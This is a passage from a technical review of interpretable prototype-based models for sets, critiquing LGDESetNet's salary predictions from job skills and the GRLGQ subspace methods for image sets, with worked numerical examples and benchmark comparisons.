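A model can predict salaries well and still select subsets of unrelated skills, which would make poor explanations. Ji and colleagues therefore add a training term based on a graph in which the link between two skills is weighted by how often they appear in the same posting. The 1,374 IT skills form 943,251 possible pairs, which is manageable, unlike the 40 trillion possible groups of five.

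The density of a subset is the average weight of the links inside it. Suppose JavaScript and HTML appear together in 20% of postings, HTML and CSS in 18%, and JavaScript and CSS in 16%. These three skills then have a density of 0.18. Adding Linux, which appears with each of them in 2% of postings, lowers the density to 0.10. The training term is minus the logarithm of the average density of the four subsets. It is 1.71 if all four have a density of 0.18 and 2.30 if all four have a density of 0.10, so training favours leaving Linux out.

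Ji and colleagues want this term to make each subset coherent, keep the subsets distinct, and rule out subsets that contain all of the skills or none. But the formula doesn't compare the subsets with one another, so four copies of {JavaScript, HTML} score better than four different subsets with lower densities. It also favours very small subsets of common skills. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the pair with the strongest link always has at least the density of any larger subset. Only the other parts of the training objective can counteract these tendencies.

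### From matches to a salary

A prototype in LGDESetNet is a row of zeros and ones with one place for each skill in the universe. A second row gives each skill an importance weight between 0 and 1. The model uses these two rows to weight the skills' vectors, pools them, and passes the result through a small two-layer network. It does the same with each selected subset, then puts the squared distance d² between the two resulting vectors into ProtoPNet's similarity formula, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). Because the subsets and prototypes use the same skill vectors, a subset with C can be close to a prototype with C++.

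For each prototype i, the model adds up the similarities to all subsets, which gives a total sᵢ. A function called softmax turns the totals into positive weights that sum to 1, and the prediction is the weighted average of the prototypes' values vᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),  y = Σ wᵢvᵢ.

The following example has only two subsets and two prototypes, with values of 15 and 13, and ε = 0.0001.

| | Prototype 1 (value 15) | Prototype 2 (value 13) |
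|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from subset 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Squared distance from subset 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Similarity to subset 1 | 2.40 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to subset 2 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Total similarity | 2.62 | 0.92 |
| Weight | 0.846 | 0.154 |

The predicted salary is 0.846 · 15 + 0.154 · 13 = 14.7.

Without prototype 2, all the weight would go to prototype 1 and the predicted salary would rise from 14.7 to 15. So the two products don't measure how much each prototype adds to the salary, even though prototype 2's product, 0.154 · 13 = 2.0, is part of the 14.7. As with mean pooling, a value below the average of the others lowers the prediction.

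The publisher's press release, HEP Journals' *AI Model Reveals Key Skill Combinations That Influence Job Salaries* (2026), suggests the additive reading. It quotes Ji as saying that, in a salary of $120,000, front-end skills might contribute $30,000 and AI knowledge another $40,000. The products do sum to the prediction, so one can report them this way, but an applicant without the AI knowledge wouldn't necessarily get $40,000 less. The press release also describes a full-stack developer whose machine-learning skills contributed more to the predicted salary despite having little to do with web development. Ji and colleagues report the opposite for what seems to be the same case, where the prototypes for algorithms and data processing had high values but contributed less because they matched the posting poorly.

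The effects of the subsets aren't additive either, because the exponential of a sum of logarithms is a product. Each prototype's weight is proportional to the product of (d² + 1)/(d² + ε) over all subsets. In the example, this is 11.0 · 1.25 = 13.7 for prototype 1 and 1.25 · 2.0 = 2.5 for prototype 2. Prototype 1 would have a weight of 0.898 with subset 1 alone and 0.9998 with four copies of it, although the copies contain no new evidence. Copies are a realistic concern because the density term doesn't discourage them, and they are unavoidable for a posting with two skills, since it has only three nonempty subsets and the model needs four.

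The small network before the comparison also makes the matches harder to check. It can place two sets close together even if they share few skills, and unlike a transport plan, the distance doesn't show which skills in one set correspond to which in the other.

### Postings that resemble no prototype

Suppose a posting is far from both prototypes, with a squared distance of 100 in all four comparisons. Each similarity is then about 0.01, both weights are 0.5, and the predicted salary is 14. A second posting, whose subsets are both at a squared distance of 0.1 from both prototypes, gets the same weights and salary. Its total similarity to each prototype is 4.8, compared with 0.02 for the first posting, but the softmax depends only on the difference between a posting's two totals. Someone who sees only the weights would conclude that both jobs are an even mix of the two prototypes, even though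 the first resembles neither. Displaying the total similarities as well would reveal the difference.

A posting that resembles none of the 64 prototypes gets roughly the plain average of all their values, so a strange combination of skills would get an ordinary-looking salary. Ji and colleagues list the five IT prototypes with the highest average values, which range from 17.751 down to 12.213. The other 59 each average at most 12.213, so the plain average over all 64 is at most 12.4 for a typical job context.

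Many poor matches can also outweigh a good one. If one subset is at a squared distance of 0.1 from a prototype and all other pairs of subsets and prototypes are far apart, that prototype gets 11/(11 + 63), or about 15% of the weight. The other 85% goes to prototypes unrelated to the posting. At 0.01, the matching prototype would get 61%. Explanations are therefore easier to read when training separates good matches from bad ones more sharply.

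### Where the values come from

A prototype's value depends on the job context, such as the city, the date, the company and the experience required. One part of the model multiplies pairs of context features to capture their joint effects, an ordinary network processes all the features together, and another network turns the combined result into one value per prototype. Ji and colleagues keep the context separate from the skills so that it affects a prototype's value but not how well the posting matches it. This separation makes the matches easier to read, but the values come from a network as opaque as the ones the model is meant to improve on.

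If this network raised both values by 5 for a posting in an expensive city, the prediction would rise from 14.7 to 19.7. Prototype 1's share would grow from 12.7 to 16.9, although the skills and matches would be the same. An explanation could avoid this confusion by starting from the average of the prototype values in the given context. That average is 14 in the original example and 19 in the expensive city, and the skills add 0.7 in both cases.

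Ji and colleagues use the values to describe the labour market. Development skills bring graduates a higher starting salary, but the growth slows with experience, whereas algorithm skills have a steadier effect. The values also dipped in the first half of 2019, which Ji and colleagues relate to the global economic downturn. These patterns come from the context network, so they are estimates of associations in the postings and don't show how learning a skill would change a particular person's salary. The dip in average values could also have come from a change in which companies were hiring.

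### Training with vectors, then switching to sets

LGDESetNet starts with a warm-up in which the prototypes are ordinary vectors that gradient descent can move freely. One training term pulls each selected subset towards its nearest prototype and each prototype towards its nearest subset. Another pushes two prototypes apart if their similarity exceeds 1, which happens when their squared distance is below about 0.58.

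Taken literally, the formula for the first of these terms finds each prototype's nearest subset among only the four from a single posting. A web-design posting would then pull all 64 prototypes towards its subsets, including any prototype about hardware. Ming and colleagues' model for sequences and Li and colleagues' model for digits avoid this problem by finding the nearest example among many inputs.

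After the warm-up, the model regularly pauses training to project its prototypes onto real sets of skills. It applies its selector to each set in a list of frequent skill sets, which are combinations that many postings contain, and uses the selected subsets as candidates. Each prototype copies the skills and weights of the candidate most similar to it, and the model recomputes the prototype's vector from these skills.

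Finding the frequent sets doesn't require checking every subset either. If too few postings contain both HBase (a database system) and CSS for the pair to be frequent, no larger set containing both can be frequent, so an algorithm can skip those larger sets. In the IT data, Ji and colleagues count a set as frequent if at least 1% of the postings, about 2,127, contain it. If this gave 5,000 frequent sets, the selector would produce at most 20,000 candidates. Comparing them with 64 prototypes would take 1.28 million distance calculations, which a computer can do quickly.

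The shortcut excludes rare combinations. An unusual pairing of skills might bring a very high salary, but projection can't turn it into a prototype. Cotter and colleagues' recipe model had the same problem with ingredient combinations that were rare in the training data.

After projection, Ji and colleagues fix each projected vector and add a learnable correction for every skill in the universe, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. For Python, SQL and Linux, corrections of 0, −0.2 and 0.3 would turn the prototype {Python, SQL} from (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0.8, 0.3), which no longer corresponds to a real set. Ji and colleagues say this step lets prototypes express uncertainty about their meaning. But it also gives up the main benefit of projection, which is showing readers an example the model actually uses. A very small correction would do little harm, but anyone who relies on the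 displayed set should check how much the predictions change when the corrections are set to zero.

Some of the prototypes that Ji and colleagues display are easier to interpret than others. The second most valuable is clear and contains "Machine Learning", "Algorithms", "Database", "Large-scale Computing", "Data Processing and Analysis", "Performance Optimization" and "Programming". The third, with a value of 14.768, contains "Storage", "HBase", "AJax", "Hardware", "Performance Test" and "PHP". It's hard to say what kind of job this describes, because it mixes website tools (Ajax and PHP) with hardware and a system for storing very large datasets (HBase). An applicant whose posting matched it would learn little. The final corrections may have added some of these skills, or the small network before the comparison may treat them as similar for reasons that aren't visible in the list.

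Ji and colleagues call the five prototypes with the highest average values the most influential. But a prototype with a high value has little influence unless it also has a large weight in many predictions. It would be better to rank the prototypes by how much each one changes the predictions.

### SESM, an earlier model that selects subsets

*Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and Ma, 2022) had already used Gumbel-Sigmoid gates to select several parts of one input. Its model, SESM, is one of the baselines for LGDESetNet. (Ji and colleagues cite Geng and colleagues' paper for SESM, but their description fits Zhang and colleagues' model.) SESM works on sequences such as heartbeats, proteins and sentences. Each of its several selectors, called heads, picks out elements that don't have to be adjacent. An encoder turns each selected part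 into a vector, a second network assigns each part a weight, and the weighted sum of the vectors goes into the final classifier.

For one restaurant review, SESM predicted three stars. The most important part of the review pointed to three stars with a weight of 0.83, and another part pointed to five stars with a weight of 0.16. SESM stores no prototypes to compare these parts with, so a reader has to look at the parts a head selects from training examples to see what it responds to.

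Zhang and colleagues noticed that some heads occasionally selected the whole sequence while others selected nothing, so they added a penalty on the share of elements each head selects. A separate penalty applies to any two heads whose selections differ in fewer than two elements. Unlike LGDESetNet's density term, this second penalty compares the selections directly, but the requirement is weak because two heads could select nearly the same 20 words and avoid the penalty by differing in two.

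In both models, unselected elements can still affect the prediction, because SESM computes the weights of its parts from the entire sequence and LGDESetNet computes its queries from the entire posting. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a model with a selector and a predictor may not always explain itself faithfully. Suppose LGDESetNet's selector picked "Linux" whenever the full posting suggested a high salary, and the rest of the model learned to treat "Linux" as a sign of one. The explanation would show "Linux" as the reason, although the selector had relied on other skills. The co-occurrence term and the shared prototypes discourage this behavior but don't rule it out.

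### How accurate is LGDESetNet?

Ji and colleagues tested the model on 405,004 job postings in four collections, each with its own universe of skills: IT (212,676 postings, 1,374 skills), designers (18,588 postings, 138 skills), high-tech companies (128,346 postings, 203 skills) and finance (45,394 postings, 385 skills). They used 60% of the postings for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over five runs.

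The table shows root-mean-square error, so lower is better. SSCN is an earlier neural network that estimates the value of skills. TesNet and ProtoConcepts are image models that build on ProtoPNet, and SetNorm is an ordinary set network whose normalisation allows more layers. Ji and colleagues adapted SESM and the image models to sets by combining them with Deep Sets and LGDESetNet's treatment of the job context.

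| Model | IT | Designer | High-tech | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCN | 4.762 | 3.841 | 3.663 | 4.037 |
| Set-Tree | 5.552 | 4.339 | 3.953 | 4.406 |
| SESM | 4.489 | 3.812 | 3.623 | 3.967 |
| ProtoPNet | 4.503 | 3.794 | 3.602 | 4.116 |
| TesNet | 4.555 | 3.804 | 3.692 | 4.241 |
| ProtoConcepts | 4.468 | 3.792 | 3.504 | 4.023 |
| Deep Sets | 4.271 | 3.504 | 3.361 | 3.835 |
| Set Transformer | 4.245 | 3.627 | 3.440 | 3.873 |
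| SetNorm | 4.231 | 3.533 | 3.414 | 3.874 |
| LGDESetNet | 4.162 | 3.473 | 3.327 | 3.775 |

Two older salary models, HSBMF and NDP-JSB, had higher errors than SSCN on all four collections. On each collection, LGDESetNet's error was 5% to 8% lower than the best self-explainable baseline's. Ji and colleagues report an average improvement of 10% over the self-explainable models, which includes the large gap between LGDESetNet and Set-Tree.

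The margin over the black-box networks is much smaller, between 0.9% and 1.6%. On three collections it is smaller than the variation between runs of the best black box, and on the IT postings the margin (0.069) is slightly larger than that variation (0.057). Ji and colleagues call the performance comparable, with slight improvements. The results are good evidence that explanations of this kind need not reduce accuracy. Every adapted self-explainable baseline did worse than plain Deep Sets on all four collections, while LGDESetNet did a little better.

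The errors are still large compared with the prototype values and the differences between them. An error of 4.2 is about a quarter to a third of the values of the five listed prototypes. The machine-learning prototype is worth 2.0 more than the front-end one on average, which is about half the typical error for one posting. An average difference can be reliable even if single predictions aren't, but an applicant can expect only a rough estimate.

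LGDESetNet is not compared with one relevant competitor, another interpretable salary model presented in *Interpretable Salary Prediction Algorithm Based on Set Utility Marginal Contribution Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Sun and Zhu worked on both models. Comparing the two models would show what prototypes offer over estimates of each skill's marginal contribution.

Ji and colleagues tested LGDESetNet without its prototypes, without its subset selection, and with ordinary projection in place of its training procedure. Each change increased the error, and removing the subset selection increased it most. On the IT postings, the error fell steeply as the number of subsets rose from one to four, and only slightly after that. The number of prototypes made little difference. Since the full training procedure includes the final corrections, some of its advantage over ordinary projection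 may come from letting prototypes move away from real sets.

None of these tests removes the job context. City, company and experience may account for much more of the accuracy than the prototypes do. Running the model with the same skill matches for every posting would show how well the context alone predicts salaries.

### Cohesion scores and user ratings

Ji and colleagues measure the quality of the selected subsets with a cohesion score, the average co-occurrence frequency over all pairs of skills in a subset. LGDESetNet scored higher than SESM on every collection: 0.126 against 0.085 for IT, 0.113 against 0.035 for designers, 0.186 against 0.095 for high-tech and 0.127 against 0.074 for finance.

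This score is almost the same quantity as the density that LGDESetNet's training rewards. SESM's training doesn't reward density, so LGDESetNet's higher score is unsurprising. The result confirms that the density term works, but it doesn't show that the selected skills determine the salary. A subset with two very common skills can score well even if the prediction hardly depends on them.

A deletion test would be more informative because it tests what the prediction depends on. Zhang and colleagues removed the most relevant parts or prototypes of each model and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. On two-class reviews, the drop was 0.480 for SESM and 0.375 for ProSeNet, the prototype model for sequences. The comparison is somewhat uneven because removing one of SESM's few parts can take away more than removing one of ProSeNet's many prototypes. Ji and colleagues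 report no such test for LGDESetNet.

In one study, 53 postgraduate students and staff with backgrounds in computer science or engineering rated three methods from 1 to 5.

| Method | Understanding | Trust | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGDESetNet | 4.421 | 4.220 | 4.623 |
| ProtoPNet | 3.927 | 3.521 | 4.028 |
| Black box | 3.742 | 3.385 | 3.046 |

For the black box, HSBMF, participants saw only a sentence saying that a trained machine-learning model had produced the result. The study therefore compared an explanation with no explanation, so we would expect the explanation to be rated higher. The comparison doesn't show that prototypes are better than another kind of explanation, such as a list of Shapley values for the same prediction. Participants also rated their understanding of the black box at 3.742 out of 5, although they had been given nothing to help them understand it. This suggests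 that the ratings reflect how comfortable people felt more than what they knew about the model.

The comparison with ProtoPNet is fairer because both methods showed prototypical sets of skills. LGDESetNet scored 0.49 points higher for understanding, 0.70 for trust and 0.60 for usability. Participants evidently preferred its presentation. But higher trust is an advantage only if people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones, and the study didn't ask participants to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

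Zhang and colleagues tested SESM more directly. Three people without training in reading heartbeats classified them with an average accuracy of 0.543 unaided, 0.610 with ProSeNet's prototypes and 0.691 with the parts that SESM selected. Three people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the same design would suit salary prediction. Participants could see the matched prototypes for a job posting and then predict how the model's estimate would change if one skill were removed.

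## How can a whole set be compared with a prototype as a subspace?

LGDESetNet can display a prototype as a list of skills, but a person's photographs have no such list. Ten pictures of one face under different lighting can differ in almost every pixel, and an eleventh under new lighting matches none of them exactly, but a weighted sum of the ten may come close to it. All the weighted sums of a set of pictures form a subspace. Mohammadi and colleagues' method for image sets, Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization (GRLGQ), learns a typical subspace for each class and compares each new set with these prototypes.

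### Turning photographs into a subspace

A picture of 20 × 20 pixels is a vector of 400 numbers. One picture spans a line through the origin, made up of its multiples, such as brighter and darker copies. Two pictures span a plane unless one is a multiple of the other, and larger sets can span more dimensions. The order of the pictures doesn't affect the subspace. Souza, Sogi and colleagues (2021) add in *Grassmannian learning mutual subspace method for image set recognition* that a subspace has a fixed size however many pictures the set contains, and tolerates noise such as an object covering part of one picture.

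To keep the subspace small, GRLGQ uses singular value decomposition, which splits the table X of image vectors into three parts:

X = PΛRᵀ.

The columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1, sorted by how strongly the pictures as a group point along them. Λ holds these strengths, and R records how much each picture contributes to each direction. GRLGQ keeps only the first d columns of P. Suppose a set contains two pictures with three pixels each, x₁ = (2, 0, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1, 0). The directions are (1, 0, 0) with strength 2 and (0, 1, 0) with strength 1. With d = 2, GRLGQ keeps both directions and drops the strengths.

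### Measuring the distance between subspaces

Principal angles describe how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between two vectors, again one from each subspace, that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until there are d angles. The paired vectors are called principal vectors.

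Suppose the prototype is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.866, 0.5). It shares the direction (1, 0, 0) with the plane of the two pictures, so the first principal angle is 0. The other pair of directions is (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.866, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.866, the cosine of 30 degrees, so the second angle is 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians. For larger subspaces, a computer multiplies Pᵀ by the matrix of the prototype's directions and applies singular value decomposition to the result. The singular values are the cosines of the angles.

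The collection of all d-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space is the Grassmann manifold, in which each subspace is one point. It is curved like the surface of the Earth, where the straight line between two cities runs underground. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path along the manifold:

√(θ₁² + … + θ_d²).

For the two planes, this is √(0² + 0.524²) = 0.524.

GRLGQ squares the angles and gives each its own weight, called a relevance factor:

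d(P, W) = Σ λₖθₖ²,

where W is the prototype and the relevance factors λₖ are at least 0 and sum to 1. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the distance between the planes is 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 0.274 = 0.219. The weights matter because some angles can't separate classes. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, for example, so their first angle is always 0.

### How GRLGQ learns its prototypes

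GRLGQ belongs to learning vector quantization, a family of methods that store labelled prototypes and give each input the label of the nearest one. The use of subspaces as class prototypes is much older than GRLGQ, and *Random features for Grassmannian kernel approximation with bounded rank-one projections* (2026) traces it to a 1967 method called CLAFIC. Souza and colleagues describe a later version by Kohonen, in which training turns a class's subspace towards examples of that class and away from examples it wrongly attracts. Kohonen's version compares single vectors with subspaces, whereas Souza and colleagues' own method, which predates GRLGQ by three years, compares whole image sets with learned subspaces.

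For each training set, GRLGQ finds the nearest prototype with the correct label, at distance d⁺, and the nearest one with a wrong label, at distance d⁻. Training tries to lower

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the prediction is correct. If the plane at distance 0.219 has the correct label and the nearest wrong prototype is at distance 0.5, μ is −0.39.

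Each update changes only these two prototypes and the relevance factors. The correct prototype moves towards the input along the principal vectors, while the wrong one moves away. Suppose one step adds 0.1 times the input's vector (0, 1, 0) to the prototype's vector (0, 0.866, 0.5). The result is (0, 0.966, 0.5), and the angle between the input's vector and the prototype's shrinks from 30 to 27.4 degrees. If the prototype had the wrong label, subtracting the same amount would widen the angle to 33.1 degrees. Singular value decomposition then makes the prototype's directions perpendicular and of length 1 again.

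Souza and colleagues object to such repairs because they take time and make the optimisation less exact. Their method moves each subspace along the curved manifold instead. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the simpler update because it takes little computation, and don't compare the two methods.

The relevance factors change more slowly. An angle gains weight if it separates the two prototypes better than the total distance does. For example, if the wrong prototype is 1.5 times as far away as the correct one, an angle whose square is twice as large for the wrong prototype gains weight, while an angle that is equal for both loses weight. In a face recognition task, the first few angles ended up with little weight because they were nearly the same for the right person and the nearest wrong one.

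### How accurate is it?

The face recognition task uses Extended Yale B, which has 28 people photographed in 9 poses under 64 lighting conditions. All the pictures of one person in one pose form a set. For each person, Mohammadi and colleagues trained on three random sets and tested on the other six, and repeated this ten times. GRLGQ averaged 90.12% accuracy, and the best competing method, GGPLCR, averaged 88.57%. Each repetition had 168 test sets, so GRLGQ classified between two and three more sets correctly on average.

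ETH-80 contains eight kinds of objects, such as cups, cows and tomatoes, with ten objects of each kind and 41 views of each object. The experiment again used ten random repetitions, each with five objects of each kind for training and five for testing. Here GGPLCR scored higher than GRLGQ, 96.75% to 94.5%. Each repetition has only 40 test sets, so this gap is less than one set per repetition.

It's hard to say whether either difference would appear again in a new experiment. GRLGQ's standard deviation across repetitions was 2.25 percentage points on Yale B and 1.87 on ETH-80. Mohammadi and colleagues copied GGPLCR's results from an earlier publication, which reports much smaller spreads. But the two sources' spreads may not be comparable. For another method, AHISD, the spread on Yale B was 0.89 points in the earlier publication and 5.54 in Mohammadi and colleagues' own run.

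The largest gain was on UCF Sports, which has 150 videos of ten activities. Mohammadi and colleagues tested on each video after training on the other 149. GRLGQ classified 120 videos correctly (80%), compared with 111 (74%) for the best earlier method.

GRLGQ's advantages in accuracy and complexity depend on the dataset, although Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that it outperforms previous work with lower complexity. It came third on ETH-80, behind two versions of the same competing method. It stores fewer numbers than GGPLCR on ETH-80 (16,005 against 60,000) but more on Yale B (about 280,000 against 134,400). Its more reliable advantage is that its size doesn't grow with the training data, because it keeps a fixed number of prototypes, whereas GGPLCR keeps an extra subspace for every training set.

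The relevance factors also make accuracy less sensitive to the choice of d. On ETH-80, the accuracy of earlier subspace methods fell below 90% when d was larger than 3. GRLGQ's accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of d, and with d = 10 the method reduced the weights of the last three angles to nearly zero.

### Tracing a decision to images and pixels

The cosine of a principal angle is the dot product of two principal vectors, one from the input and one from the prototype, so it is a sum with one term per pixel. GRLGQ's heat maps show these terms. In the golf videos, the pixels with the largest terms outline the player's body at the moment of the swing.

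These heat maps show where an input agrees with a prototype, but a reader may want to know where they differ. In the example with the planes, u is (0, 1, 0) and v is (0, 0.866, 0.5). The second pixel contributes 0.866 and the other two contribute 0. A heat map would therefore leave the third pixel blank, even though the planes are 30 degrees apart only because that pixel is 0.5 in the prototype's vector and 0 in the input's.

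Each principal vector of the input is a weighted sum of the original images, so the weights show how much each image contributes to it. Running the decomposition backwards gives these weights from the matrices R and Λ. In the example, (1, 0, 0) is half of x₁, and (0, 1, 0) is x₂.

Mohammadi and colleagues used both techniques on a tomato that GRLGQ had classified as an apple. It was slightly closer to the apple prototype (a distance of 0.465) than to the tomato prototype (0.468), and the second and seventh principal vectors accounted for most of the difference. On these vectors, the most influential pixels for the tomato prototype were in the background, while those for the apple prototype included the fruit itself. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the tomato's apple-like shape and the absence of anything resembling sepals, the small green leaves at the stem, misled the model.

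A tomato prototype that responds to the background may have learned how the photographs were taken. A developer could test this by replacing the background and running the model again. The suggestion about shape and sepals is a human interpretation of the heat maps, and Mohammadi and colleagues present it as a possibility. Because the distances differ by less than 1%, many small changes to the pictures could also have reversed the decision, so it may not have had one main cause.

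### Dividing the distance among the elements

GRLGQ can show which images matter for one angle, but it doesn't give an image's effect on the whole decision. The distance uses squared angles, and a squared angle doesn't split into a sum over images as its cosine does. Mohammadi and Ghosh (2024), in *A Prototype-Based Model for Set Classification*, which they revised in April 2025, replace the distance with

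d(P, W) = 1 − Σ λₖ cos θₖ.

For the two planes, the distance is 1 − (0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.866) = 0.107. Each cosine is the dot product of u and v, and u is a weighted sum of the input's elements, so the distance splits exactly into one part per element. Picture x₁ contributes 0.2 to the similarity and x₂ contributes 0.693. These add up to 0.893, leaving a distance of 0.107.

An element's score for the decision is its part in the similarity to the nearest correct prototype minus its part in the similarity to the nearest wrong one. (As printed, Mohammadi and Ghosh's formula uses the same weights for the elements in both comparisons. The input's principal vectors are generally different for each prototype, so one should split the two distances separately and then subtract.)

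For a correctly classified horse from ETH-80, whose nearest wrong class was dog, the highest-scoring picture scored 0.0166, and its most influential pixels showed the mane. Mohammadi and Ghosh illustrate the decision with the top four pictures, but their appendix lists scores for 40. Of these, 17 are negative, which means those pictures made the horse look more like a dog. All 40 scores add up to about 0.052, and the top four add up to 0.044. Someone who saw only those four wouldn't learn how much evidence in the set favored dog.

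As with mean pooling, an exact split doesn't measure the effect of deleting an element. If the set contained a second copy of x₂, each copy would get half of the 0.693, or about 0.346, but removing one copy would leave the subspace and the distance unchanged.

The new distance has little effect on accuracy. Mohammadi and Ghosh's model reached 90.18% on Extended Yale B, 94.00% on ETH-80 and 79.33% on UCF Sports. On UCF Sports, it classified one fewer video correctly than GRLGQ.

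### Documents as sets of word vectors

Mohammadi and Ghosh also apply their model to texts. A pretrained word model such as GloVe turns each word into a vector, and the document becomes the subspace of its word vectors, so the model ignores word order. They compare their model with three transformers, which are language networks built from attention layers. Two of these, BERT and RoBERTa, are large general models, and the third, Longformer, is for long texts.

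| Accuracy in % | Reuters-8 (news topics) | Hyperpartisan (biased articles) | Arxiv-4 (research papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Ghosh, GloVe vectors | 97.95 | 91.80 | 96.74 |
| GRLGQ, GloVe vectors | 97.93 | 91.28 | 96.65 |
| BERT, all parameters trained | 98.04 | 90.77 | 96.35 |
| RoBERTa, all parameters trained | 98.08 | 90.77 | 95.45 |
| Longformer | not reported | not reported | 95.12 |

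Mohammadi and Ghosh say their model outperforms the transformers on the last two collections. The evidence from Hyperpartisan is weak because the test set has only 65 articles. BERT classified 59 of them correctly (90.77%), while the subspace model averaged 91.80% over three runs, which corresponds to 60 correct in two runs and 59 in the third. On Arxiv-4, the subspace model leads BERT by about ten papers out of some 2,400. Mohammadi and Ghosh ran each transformer only once, so we can't tell how much its accuracy would vary between runs.

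The savings in computation are clearer. On Arxiv-4, training the subspace model took 76 minutes on six processor cores, while training BERT took 171 minutes on a graphics processor. The subspace model has about 48,000 trainable parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT, but this count excludes its word vectors, which come from a pretrained model. With vectors from BERT, the subspace model reached 98.17% on Reuters-8, slightly more than BERT, but BERT then has to process every document.

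Identifying a text's topic often doesn't seem to require word order. The results don't show how the method would handle texts in which order changes the meaning, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

The explanation lists the words with the highest scores. For a news report about American oil imports, these include "oil", "opec", "foreign" and "petroleum". "Opec" scores highly although it occurs only twice, so the list isn't just a count of frequent words. "Pct" also scores highly, and Mohammadi and Ghosh take it to be Premier Composite Technologies, a supplier to the industry. But the report contains phrases such as "as much as pct of its oil", in which someone has evidently removed a number before the abbreviation for "per cent". The score correctly shows that the word counted towards the prediction, but it doesn't show why, and the mistaken reason was Mohammadi and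 Ghosh's own interpretation.

Like ProtoPNet, Mohammadi and Ghosh's model can treat a single photograph as a set of patch vectors, but it compares each prototype with the subspace spanned by all the patches rather than only with the best-matching patch. On photographs of 200 bird species, its accuracy was 87.4% with one image network, compared with 85.5% for the best other prototype model using that network. With a newer network, its accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 87.8% for the best other model.

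### What a subspace leaves out

A subspace doesn't record how many elements a set has, or in what proportions. The earlier slides with 1% and 99% tumour, which the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances couldn't tell apart, are a problem here too. If normal patches have the vector (1, 0, 0) and tumour patches have (0, 1, 0), both slides span the same plane, so with d = 2 the distance between them is 0. With d = 1, each slide keeps only its more common kind of patch, and the two are 90 degrees apart, the largest possible angle. The smaller d also removes a single tumour patch that might decide a diagnosis. The strengths in Λ would show the proportions, but neither model uses them in its distance.

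Part of this loss is useful for faces. If every picture in a set becomes twice as bright, the subspace stays the same, and a person's identity shouldn't depend on the exposure. But a subspace contains mixtures that no camera could produce, including negatives of the pictures. Other methods, which *DCSCR* (2025) reviews, describe an image set by its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its pictures. The hull excludes negatives and brightened copies. Using it doesn't guarantee better predictions, since the convex-hull method in Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison reached only 62.38% on Extended Yale B and 75.50% on ETH-80.

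### Can people read a principal vector?

The individual vectors in a subspace prototype can sometimes be interpreted. In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues compared single photographs of faces with subspace prototypes. One vector in a person's prototype looked like the face in good light and had a weight of 0.95 in reconstructing a well-lit photograph. For a photograph with the right side in shadow, the weight of another vector rose to 0.61. A reader can understand the second reconstruction as a normal view of the face plus a correction for the lighting.

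Other principal vectors are harder to interpret because they add some pictures and subtract others, so they can have negative pixel values and may not look like any object. The prototype also has no fixed list of vectors to display, because infinitely many pairs of perpendicular vectors span the same plane. GRLGQ picks the pair that best fits the input, so the vectors displayed for the same prototype can differ between sets, and a user who learns to recognise one display may not recognise the next.

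*Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* describes a related decomposition, CX/CUR, that is easier to interpret because it builds its summary from original rows and columns of the data. For an image set, it would represent the subspace by a few of the actual photographs. Neither GRLGQ nor Mohammadi and Ghosh's model does this. GRLGQ starts its image-set prototypes from real training sets, but training then moves them away from those sets, and GRLGQ has no projection step like ProtoPNet's to bring them back.

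### Why job skills are a poor fit

The simplest way to turn skills into vectors is to give each skill its own coordinate. The postings {Python, SQL, Linux} and {Python, SQL, HTML} then have principal angles of 0, 0 and 90 degrees. Between any two postings, every angle is either 0 or 90 degrees, so the distance only counts the skills they share. Training would still rotate the prototypes through the angles in between, where they don't correspond to any list of skills.

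Learned skill vectors make the angles more informative, but without the strengths, a small difference between two similar skills would count as much as a second, unrelated skill. With the earlier vectors (1, 0) for C, (0.9, 0.1) for C++ and (0, 1) for Linux, the sets {C, C++} and {C, Linux} both span the whole plane, so their distance is 0. With more coordinates, the two subspaces would rarely coincide exactly, but the second direction of {C, C++} would still come from the small difference between the two languages. Short postings also limit the dimension, because three skills span at most three dimensions. For UCF Sports, Mohammadi and colleagues had to stop at d = 22 because the shortest video has 22 frames.

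Subspaces can still work for discrete elements, as the document results show. *Subspace Representations for Soft Set Operations and Sentence Similarities* (Ishibashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2022) represents sets of words as subspaces of a pretrained word space. It defines union, intersection and a graded form of membership, and these operations outperform ordinary vector-based ones at comparing sentences and retrieving sets. Graded membership could also help display a learned prototype by listing the skills whose vectors lie closest to its subspace. That list might combine skills that no employer has asked for together, so it would still need checking against real postings.

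## How do prototypes work on tissue slides and point clouds?

A single patch of a tissue slide is a small picture that a pathologist can recognise, so most prototype models for slides let each prototype represent one kind of patch. They then describe a slide by how its patches match the prototypes. This is simpler than using subspace prototypes, which can combine photographs into a vector that doesn't resemble any real picture.

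What such prototypes explain depends on what the model uses after the matching step. If it uses only the matches, the prototypes determine the output. If it uses richer vectors that the prototypes helped to build, pictures of the prototypes show which kinds of tissue the model distinguishes, but not how it reached its decision.

### ProtoMIL and PANTHER

ProtoMIL, which Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds ProtoPNet's prototypes to attention pooling. It replaces each patch's vector with a list of similarities, one for each prototype. Attention pooling averages these lists over the slide, and a linear layer turns the averages into a score for each class:

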